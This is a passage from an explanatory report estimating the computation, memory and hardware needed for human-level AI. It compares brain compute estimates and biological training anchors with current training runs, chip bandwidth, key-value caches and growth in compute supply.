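The visual cortex estimate starts with EfficientNet-B2, another image-recognition network, which uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because people still recognise images better than the network does. He then assumes that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the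 adjustments "very made-up", so the agreement with the spike count is weak evidence.

The two retina estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, although the retina is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system. The lower estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who assumed that the retina's function was to detect edges and motion. The retina also does other things, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. The neural networks behind the higher estimate capture more of this behaviour but may use far more computation than it requires.

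The energy estimate uses Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts could therefore power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, and usually many more, so a conventional computer on the same power could not exceed about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This limit may not apply to the brain, since its operations may not resemble FLOPs and computation is possible in principle with very few erasures.

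Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%. Carlsmith acknowledges that the interviews may have biased the result downwards, because the people who agreed to talk were not a representative sample. Still, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s seems a reasonable central estimate, though it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

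### Which biological details matter?

Estimates for whole brain emulation, the attempt to copy a particular brain's workings in a computer, can be much larger. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed at different levels of detail. Modelling groups of neurons would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, modelling individual spiking neurons about 10¹⁸, and modelling the electrical behaviour of each part of each cell about 10²². Tracking the distribution of protein complexes inside the cells would take about 10³⁰.

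Each finer level of detail in a brain simulation adds more things to track and requires the computer to update them more often. Even the choice of when to update has a large effect. With 10¹⁴ synapses each receiving 0.1 spikes a second, a program that does one operation per synapse only when a spike arrives needs 10¹³ FLOP/s. If it instead updates every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, it needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's calculation, replacing each neuron with a deep neural network, as Beniaguev and colleagues did for a single cell in 2020, could bring the total for the brain to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

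Researchers still don't know which level of detail is necessary, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which revisits the 2008 roadmap. The obvious test is to simulate a simple animal and remove details until the simulation stops behaving like the animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Models now reproduce some of its behaviours, but when Carlsmith was writing, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

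More data may not settle the question quickly. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience techniques on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a simple chip from the 1970s. Although they could observe and change anything in the simulation, the techniques did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

A human-level AI system only has to do the tasks that people can do, by whatever means. It doesn't have to be an emulation, a term Zanichelli and colleagues reserve for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. The estimates of 10²² and above are therefore relevant only if intelligent behaviour depends on details that no simpler program could replace, and the case for that is weak.

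### One brain and one AI chip

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, the figure Epoch AI uses in *Largest AI Data Center* (2026). That is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twice Carlsmith's central estimate. Matching a brain would take 50 H100s if the top of the range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is right. One H100 would match 200 brains if the bottom is right.

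The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Its peak speed is therefore about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which exceeds the speed that Carlsmith considers more than 90% likely to be enough to match the brain.

Today's language models also use an amount of computation within the range estimated for the brain. A model with a trillion parameters that uses all of them for every token needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they need less computation.

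Some would put the requirement lower still. The brain's synapse count is probably nearer 10¹⁴ than 10¹⁵, and simulating neurons may be a wasteful way to get the same result. A laptop does vastly less work when it multiplies two numbers directly than when it simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, a programmer who understood what the brain's circuits compute could presumably program that computation directly. On this argument, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s should be more than enough, and a single high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, comes close at about 8 × 10¹³.

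The main objection is that these chips reach their advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, in which nearly every number is used. The brain's connections are sparse, and few neurons fire at any moment. A chip that stores the missing connections as zeros still multiplies by those zeros. If a dense version of the network had 10¹⁵ entries and ran 100 times a second, it would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

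The chip also has to fetch data from memory, and the gaming card's memory delivers about 10¹² bytes a second. If each of 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second required one byte from memory, supplying the data would take about 100 cards, however fast they did arithmetic. Defenders of the low estimate reply that the brain's synapses probably hold much less distinct information than their number suggests. They may be right, but their estimate then depends on an efficient program that nobody has written.

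Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, which is often not the case in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than processing speed, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal brains. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that improvements in the running speed of AI models can also be much larger than the chips' FLOP/s would suggest. The comparison with one H100 is best read as showing that arithmetic is not the obstacle.

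### Biological anchors for training

The computation needed for training is harder to estimate because nobody knows which learning process to count. In 2020, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used biology to set out several possibilities in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. This differs somewhat from matching an educated adult, but the estimates of computation are relevant to both.

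The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

The evolution anchor also counts the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Cotra estimated that together they averaged about 10²⁵ FLOP/s over roughly a billion years, which is 10¹⁶ seconds to the nearest power of ten. The total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor.

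Cotra thought the truth probably lay between the lifetime and evolution anchors, and gave them weights of only 5% and 10%. Most of the remaining weight went to neural-network anchors, which assume an artificial network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, or somewhat more, and use scaling laws to estimate how much training data it would need. As a rough illustration, under the present rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with one parameter for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, and training it would take 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵, or 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

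These anchors also depend on what Cotra called the horizon length, which is how long a system must act before its performance can be judged. This is almost no time for predicting the next word but may be months for running a research project. If every training example took a day of the model's time instead of a second, the same number of examples would require 86,400 times as much computation. Cotra therefore used horizons from seconds to years, which spread the estimates over many powers of ten. Another anchor assumed a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained over long horizons.

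The horizon is probably the most important unknown in the scheme. Developers have shown that models can apply much of what they learn from short tasks to longer ones, which favours the lower compute estimates. But the tasks that models still do badly, such as running an experiment from start to finish, are often the ones where good feedback comes late.

### The largest training runs

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware, the length of the training run and whatever is known about the model. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Bhatia (2026) has since given a higher figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for training GPT-6 Astra, in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*. This is a New York Times article that the magazine Internazionale published in Italian.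 The table compares the estimates with the lifetime anchor.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00002 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.005 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 1,000 |

The figure for Astra is plausible given its training hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. If training used 40% of that capacity, 100,000 chips would run at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 58 days.

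Astra may not have used the most training compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that the largest model of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train and was probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. These estimates are too rough to show which of the two models used more, but the largest training runs now use around 10²⁷ FLOP.

These totals cover only the final training run, not the experiments a company uses to find a good design, which can take more computation than the run itself. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more computation overall than developing GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. In the comparison with biology, such experiments are more like evolution than a person's upbringing.

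### What follows from passing the lifetime anchor

If these figures are right, training GPT-3.5 already took more computation than a person's brain performs in 32 years. Bhatia prompted the early GPT models with "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1 produced a story about a telephone call, and GPT-2 wrongly stated that Einstein was born in Berlin and studied in Vienna. GPT-3.5 wrote a correct short paragraph. This is impressive progress, but a 32-year-old can do much more than write such a paragraph.

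Astra was trained with nearly 400 times as much computation as GPT-3.5. It solves research-level mathematics problems that very few people can solve, yet Epoch AI's staff would not have accepted any of its work on their own tasks without revision. A human lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough by itself to produce a human-level system.

One explanation is that the brain does more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it does 10¹⁷, the lifetime anchor rises to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Astra used only ten times that. If it does 10²¹, the anchor rises to 10³⁰ FLOP, a thousand times more than Astra used. The failures of today's models can't rule this out. But most of Carlsmith's methods give lower figures, and it would be odd if the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP/s to do office work when models write competent programs with about 10¹⁴.

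Another explanation is that evolution gave the brain a better learning method, and an artificial network has to make up the difference with more training. The way the brain seems to allocate its computation gives this some support. By the 6ND rule, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters and a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP could process about 1.7 billion tokens, or a little under two a second for 32 years. Developers with the same budget would train a network of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. The brain thus has about a thousand times as many adjustable connections as they would choose, and about a thousandth of the experience. For a transformer, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss about 0.88 above the minimum with the brain's allocation, compared with 0.14 with the developers'. A synapse isn't really a parameter, and the formula comes from much smaller networks, but a gap this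 wide suggests that the brain learns in a way that today's scaling laws don't describe.

Some failures also don't depend on the amount of training. For example, a model whose parameters are frozen after training can't store in them what it learns during use.

None of this refutes the lifetime anchor, which estimates only how much computation a learning method as efficient as the brain's would require. Cotra gave it a low weight because nobody had such a method. But the record does show that nobody can infer human-level ability from a training budget, and forecasts that 10²⁴ FLOP of training would be enough for human-level AI have already failed.

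### Is the brain a useful guide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, rejects estimates based on the brain's computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. For example, Moravec estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to match people by around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody had software that could make them generally intelligent.

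The amount of computation a computer needs to match the brain also varies enormously from task to task. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster than any person, with a minute fraction of the brain's hardware, and a phone can beat the world chess champion. Yet even with data centres full of chips, no one has built a robot that can take over the housework in an unfamiliar home. A single figure for the brain's computing power averages over these differences, so it can't be used to work out how many operations a particular ability would need, which depends on the program.

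Carlsmith largely accepts the point. He claims only that the brain shows a physical system can have general intelligence on 20 watts, and that the estimates give a rough upper bound on the arithmetic needed to run such a system. The actual requirement could be far lower, just as a better bridge design could use fewer bricks than an existing bridge. The requirement could exceed the bound only if the estimates leave out something essential about the brain, or if developers never find software as efficient as the brain's.

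This is a good reply to objections about running costs. Anyone who says that running human-level AI would take an impossible amount of computing power has to explain why the brain would need millions of times more than Carlsmith's central figure. Electricity is also cheap compared with wages. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 50 of them use about 35 kilowatts, which costs $3.50 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting cooling or the chips themselves.

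The reply is much weaker for training. A lifetime of learning starts from a brain that evolution designed, so 10²⁴ FLOP is an upper bound only for developers who can match that design. A bound that includes the computation needed to find the design would be nearer 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 10¹⁴ times the largest run so far, and no conceivable data centre could supply that. If someone discovers a learning method as good as the brain's, the necessary computation has probably been available since 2022. Developers with a worse method would have to make up for it with more computation, and the biological estimates place the amount only somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP.

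## How much storage and memory would it need?

Estimates of the brain's computing power assume that enough memory is available. A human-level system needs storage for everything it has learned, fast memory for its current task, and a connection fast enough to keep the arithmetic units supplied with data. Storage is the easiest of these to provide, even assuming that every synapse in the brain matters.

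### How much a synapse can hold

The brain seems to keep lasting memories largely in the strengths of its synapses, so multiplying the number of synapses by the bits each can hold gives a rough estimate of the brain's memory capacity. A synapse with two distinguishable strengths holds one bit, and one with 26 holds about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) derived the figure of 26 in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a piece of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories. The piece was six thousandths of a millimetre wide and contained 449 synapses. A synapse's size is a good guide to its strength, but to learn how precisely the brain sets that size, the researchers needed synapses with identical histories. They found some because one neuron's outgoing fibre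 occasionally touches the same branch of another neuron twice. Both synapses then receive the same signals, and the same cell responds.

Across 17 such pairs from three animals, the two synapses were nearly the same size, with a typical variation of about 8%. Synapses from one fibre onto different branches varied by 39%. Sizes in the whole sample covered a sixtyfold range. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time. By that standard, each size is about 17% larger than the one below it, and the range holds 26 sizes. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the estimate depends little on the threshold.

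At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 59 terabytes and 10¹⁵ hold 590 terabytes. The 4.7-bit estimate comes from a few pairs of synapses in one region of the rat brain, but the tenfold uncertainty about the number of synapses probably matters more than the exact number of bits per synapse.

A synapse can't take on such a precise value quickly, because it responds unreliably to individual spikes. If it releases its chemical signal with probability p each time a spike arrives, averaging the releases to a relative variation CV takes

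n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

spikes. With p = 0.1 and CV = 0.083, that is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second.

Counting possible synaptic strengths is also an odd way to measure memory. An observer who could inspect every synapse could read all the bits, but a brain has to retrieve them through the firing of its own neurons.

 

*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* therefore treats the count of strengths as an upper bound on what strengths alone can store. Wiring can also store information. If a new synapse could form at any of 1,000 places, the choice of place would store about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), twice as much as the synapse's strength.

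### How much people remember

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer approached the question by estimating how much people remember. As Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. Many tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which pick up even vague memories. To correct for lucky guesses, the results were compared with those of people who hadn't been shown or played the material.

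Suppose people would score 50% on true-or-false questions by guessing, and score 90% after studying the material. Each answer then reveals about half a bit of memory. Landauer divided the total number of bits by the time spent studying and got close to two bits a second for every kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that rate gives 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or about 370 megabytes. Merkle puts the lifetime total at somewhat over 10⁹ bits and considers it accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

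The synapse count is at least 100,000 times larger than Landauer's estimate of human memory. This is partly because his tests leave out most of what a brain learns, such as how to ride a bicycle, an example Merkle gives. The tests also measure only what a person adds to existing knowledge. Someone who remembers a sentence relies on years of learning English, which takes up synapses but isn't counted in the score.

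Even if skills, perception and language took a thousand times as much room as remembered facts, the estimated capacity of the brain's synapses would still be at least a hundred times the information stored. Redundancy probably explains much of this gap. Neurons are noisy and some die, so a memory that depended on a few synapses would not last. Memories that share synapses also interfere with each other, which limits how many a network can recall reliably. And some distinguishable differences in synapse size may not record anything useful.

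The larger figure therefore applies to copying every synapse. A system that only has to store what a person knows could presumably work with far less.

### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers can measure storage in a language model more directly, because they control its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic facts, each made up of a subject, an attribute and a value, such as a country, its capital and the city's name. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew how much information they contained. If each invented person has one of 256 possible birthplaces, for example, each birthplace contains 8 bits of information. Models stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and could still store that much when the researchers reduced each parameter to 8 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore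 hold about 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation using random data, which has no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. On data that did have patterns, a model that had reached its capacity began to generalise and memorised less about individual examples.

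The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers to memorise random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, though it describes its maxima as results of those runs, not as limits of the architecture. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from their factual knowledge, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits.

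| Store | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 590 terabytes |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 59 terabytes |
| A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits | 3.6 × 10¹² | 450 gigabytes |
| A trillion parameters at 2 bits | 2 × 10¹² | 250 gigabytes |
| Landauer's estimate of usable human memory | about 10⁹ | about 125 megabytes |

The two rows for a trillion parameters are extrapolated from much smaller models, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand to change the comparison with Landauer's figure.

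### Why do models know more facts than people?

A model with a trillion parameters has between a hundredth and a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, yet it stores more facts than any living person. The most obvious reason is the amount of text it is trained on. At two bits a second, a person would need 32,000 years to take in 2 × 10¹² bits. A person's memory for facts probably never comes close to filling the available synapses.

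Training also adjusts all of a language model's parameters only to predict tokens, whereas a brain uses most of its synapses to see, move and keep a body alive. The comparison also favours the model because it counts only facts that people can put into words. It leaves out knowledge such as how to recognise a cousin's walk or find the light switch in a dark kitchen. These explanations are informed guesses, and it isn't clear how much each contributes.

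These figures suggest that GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories had little to do with a shortage of space. Storing two bits a second through a year of full-time work, or 2,000 hours, would take less than two megabytes.

Matching the whole synapse count would also be feasible with existing hardware. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips beside each processor, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Three racks could hold 59 terabytes, and 29 could hold 590. Nvidia had sold about 21,000 of these racks by the end of 2025.

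The same rack can perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second at 4-bit precision, which is a thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but it has at best a third of a brain's storage. AI hardware has far less memory relative to its computing speed than a brain does.

### Reading the parameters

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte. NVIDIA (2026) gives the memory of both the GB300 and its successor, Rubin, as 288 gigabytes per chip, so the parameters alone fill most of the memory on four chips. Training takes more memory, because the program also keeps a gradient and usually some running averages for every parameter.

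Speed is a tighter constraint than space. Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses 100 billion parameters per token. The chips must fetch 100 gigabytes from memory to produce that token. A GB200 or GB300 chip reads 8 terabytes a second, so with one chip's worth of bandwidth the fetch takes

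100 gigabytes / 8 terabytes per second = 12.5 milliseconds

and a single stream of text can't exceed 80 tokens a second. The arithmetic is 2 × 10¹¹ operations, which takes 0.04 milliseconds at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The arithmetic units therefore spend more than 99% of the time waiting.

Spreading the model over more chips raises the limit, because the chips read their shares of the model at the same time. A full rack reads 576 terabytes a second, enough in theory for 5,760 tokens a second. But Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 real test runs and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token, which alone limits a stream to 200 tokens a second.

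Even 80 tokens a second is more than twenty times the pace of ordinary speech, so bandwidth doesn't prevent a model from keeping up with a person. It does make the model expensive to run, particularly if it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

### The key-value cache

A model at work also has to store its context. Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens for each new one. Recomputing them every time would be very wasteful, so the software saves them in a key-value cache. Its size per token is

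2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. Heads are copies of the attention operation that run side by side within a layer, each with its own queries. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, the cache takes

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

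or about half a megabyte per token. At the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, one user's cache is 66 gigabytes. A GB300 rack that held the model's parameters in 16-bit form would have room for about 300 such users.

By Landauer's rate, a person retains about 14 kilobytes from a waking day. An office worker might read, hear and write 20,000 words in that day, or about 27,000 tokens. Llama's cache for those tokens takes 14 gigabytes, a million times what the person retains. A person keeps the gist, but the cache stores a detailed record of every token at every layer, which is why models can find an exact phrase in a long document and why long contexts need so much memory.

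### The memory wall

Arithmetic speed tends to grow faster than memory bandwidth, so each new processor spends more of its time waiting for data. Computer designers have called this the "memory wall" since the 1990s. For example, Epoch AI's figures show that from the GB200 to the GB300, a rack's arithmetic speed at 4-bit precision rose by 50%, from 720 to 1,080 quadrillion operations a second, while its memory bandwidth stayed at 576 terabytes a second.

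Dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it reads to run at full speed. For the GB200 rack, this number is 1,250. A 4-bit parameter takes half a byte and is used in two operations per token, so processing one stream of text requires only four operations per byte. To run at full speed, the rack would need to process about 300 tokens each time it reads a parameter.

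Memory bandwidth is not falling further behind compute everywhere, though. NVIDIA gives Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes a second per chip, 2.4 times the GB300's, with no increase in memory capacity. Across all the chips in use, Epoch AI estimates that total bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year and total compute 3.4-fold. The older trend of compute outgrowing bandwidth is therefore a poor basis for predicting that memory will halt progress.

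### Serving many users at once

The main remedy is batching, in which the chips read each parameter once and use it for many users' tokens. Epoch AI worked out the effect for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a GB200 rack with each user sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000.

The calculation assumes that a job takes as long as the slower of its two parts, arithmetic and data movement. Reading a prompt is mostly limited by arithmetic, because the model processes all its tokens together. Writing the answer is mostly limited by bandwidth, because the tokens come one at a time. The software can overlap the two by reading some users' prompts while it writes other users' answers. For B users, the time in milliseconds is then roughly the larger of

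1.5B (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5B (data movement)

The 869 is the time it takes to read 500 gigabytes of parameters 1,000 times, and the 0.5B is mainly the time it takes to read the users' caches.

| Users at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 300 | 294,000 | 980 |
| 869 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 |

Going from 100 users to 869 multiplies the total output by six and slows each user by less than a third. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, and extra users only make everyone wait. (The formula is less accurate for small batches. It assumes that the chips read every expert at each step, which is realistic only when there are enough users to need nearly all of them.)

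Real systems are slower. After adjusting for the test runs, Epoch AI put a rack's output at about 400,000 tokens a second. That figure already includes the gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. This can triple the speed of writing, and it raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Batching helps much less with long contexts. Users can share the parameters, but each needs a separate cache, and attention takes more arithmetic as the context grows. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second for users with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million, one-fortieth as many, for users with 128,000-token prompts.

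### Smaller numbers and smaller caches

Lower precision reduces the space and bandwidth a model needs. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Each number is multiplied by an 8-bit scale factor shared by a group of 16 values, and by a further factor shared by the whole block of parameters. If a group's overall scale is 0.02, its positive values can be 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 or 0.12, so a parameter of 0.052 is rounded to 0.06 or 0.04.

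The shared scale adds half a bit per value, so each value takes 4.5 bits. Numbers stored in 16 bits take about 3.6 times as much memory, close to NVIDIA's figure of roughly 3.5. In the earlier example, the limit on a single stream would rise from 80 to about 142 tokens a second. NVIDIA says the format preserves accuracy. But the saving can't be repeated many times. If a parameter can hold up to 3.6 bits of information, as Morris and colleagues found, a model filled close to that capacity must lose information when each parameter shrinks to two bits.

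Mixtures of experts save bandwidth and arithmetic but no space, since all the experts have to be in memory in case a token needs them. NVIDIA recommends spreading the experts over eight or more chips, which leaves each chip more room for caches and lets it reuse each of its experts across more tokens.

Caches have shrunk a great deal. In Llama 3.1 405B, groups of 16 query heads share one set of keys and values, which cuts the cache from about 8 megabytes per token to about half a megabyte. Kimi K2.6 stores a single short vector per token in each layer and derives the keys and values for all its heads from that. Epoch AI calculates that its cache takes 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token, a fifteenth of Llama's. Storing each number in half as many bits accounts for a factor of two, and the compression accounts for the rest. The compression makes attention take roughly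 four times as much arithmetic as in a standard model of the same shape, but this is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

At 35 kilobytes per token, an office worker's year of 5 million words would need a cache of about 233 gigabytes, which fits on one GB300 chip. But the chip would have to read the whole cache for every new token. At 8 terabytes a second, that limits the stream to 34 tokens a second, not counting the time needed to read the model's parameters. As plain text, the same words take up about 30 megabytes.

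A cache doesn't need to stay in the fastest memory while it is idle. Coding agents often pause while a program or test runs. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that long coding-agent sessions now dominate commercial use, and their benchmark reuses over 95% of the cached context from one step to the next. NVIDIA's software moves idle caches to ordinary memory attached to the main processor, which holds up to 1.5 terabytes and transfers data at 1.8 terabytes a second. Reloading Llama's 66-gigabyte cache would take under 40 milliseconds, while recomputing it would take over 10¹⁷ operations, or about 20 seconds on one Blackwell chip.

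### Linear attention

Linear attention does away with the growing cache altogether. Standard attention passes each match between a query q and a key k through an exponential function, so the model needs every key separately. Without that function, the sum over earlier tokens can be rearranged:

Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

The part in brackets on the right is a table of numbers that doesn't depend on the query. The model adds each new token to the table and can then discard that token's key and value. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, the table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries per head, as many as an ordinary cache needs for 64 tokens. After 128,000 tokens, the table is still the same size, while the cache would be 2,000 times larger than the table.

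The table has a fixed capacity, however. It can keep at most 128 keys fully separate, and beyond that, memories start to blur together, much as they do in models that compress their reading into parameters. Some developers compromise by using standard attention in only one of every few layers. Using it in one layer of four shrinks the cache by about 75% and still lets the model look up exact details. A human-level system probably does not need a perfect record, since people manage without one, but much of what makes today's models useful depends on precise recall of code and documents.

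### The Inference Performance Index

FLOP/s has become a poor measure of how much work a chip can do, because so much depends on memory. When memory bandwidth is the limit, a GB300 generates a given batch of answers no faster than a GB200, even though its arithmetic is 50% faster. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

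Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to chip sales and found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore supported about 77% more agent work than a year earlier, probably because newer systems improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. This is the opposite of the trend expected from the memory wall.

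NVIDIA reports a much larger gain. It says a Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times as much output per megawatt on the SemiAnalysis benchmark as a GB300 rack with the same memory capacity per chip. The 30-fold gain is the best case, measured at 160 tokens a second per user, a speed at which the GB300 rack probably can't serve many people at once. It isn't comparable to Epoch AI's figure of 4.6, which covers a year's growth in the stock of chips and so also depends on how many chips companies bought. Both figures still count against the idea that memory is a hard limit on running AI agents, since engineers have found large gains without adding memory to each chip.

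## Can the supply of chips, memory, power and money keep up?

Better engineering is one of three sources of growth in the useful computing power available to AI developers. The others are cheaper hardware and bigger budgets. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth of all three to estimate the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms:

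1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Operations per dollar grow 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold. Together they increase compute 3.75-fold a year, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs over the past decade. Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, so developers need a third as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same performance. Including this gain brings the total to 11.25-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten.

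Each factor is uncertain, and multiplying them also multiplies their errors. Epoch AI has its own estimates for hardware and algorithms. For spending, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies are increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year.

| Yearly growth factor | Genewein and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 1.5 | 1.35 (1.25 to 1.47) |
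| Spending on hardware | 2.5 | about 1.7 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3, perhaps 6 | 3 (2 to 6) |

The lowest figure in each row gives growth of 4.3 times a year, and the highest gives 22.5. Over five years, the low rate produces a 1,400-fold increase and the high rate a nearly six-million-fold one. Long-run averages can also hide reversals. The rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, so a company that rented its chips got fewer operations per dollar than before.

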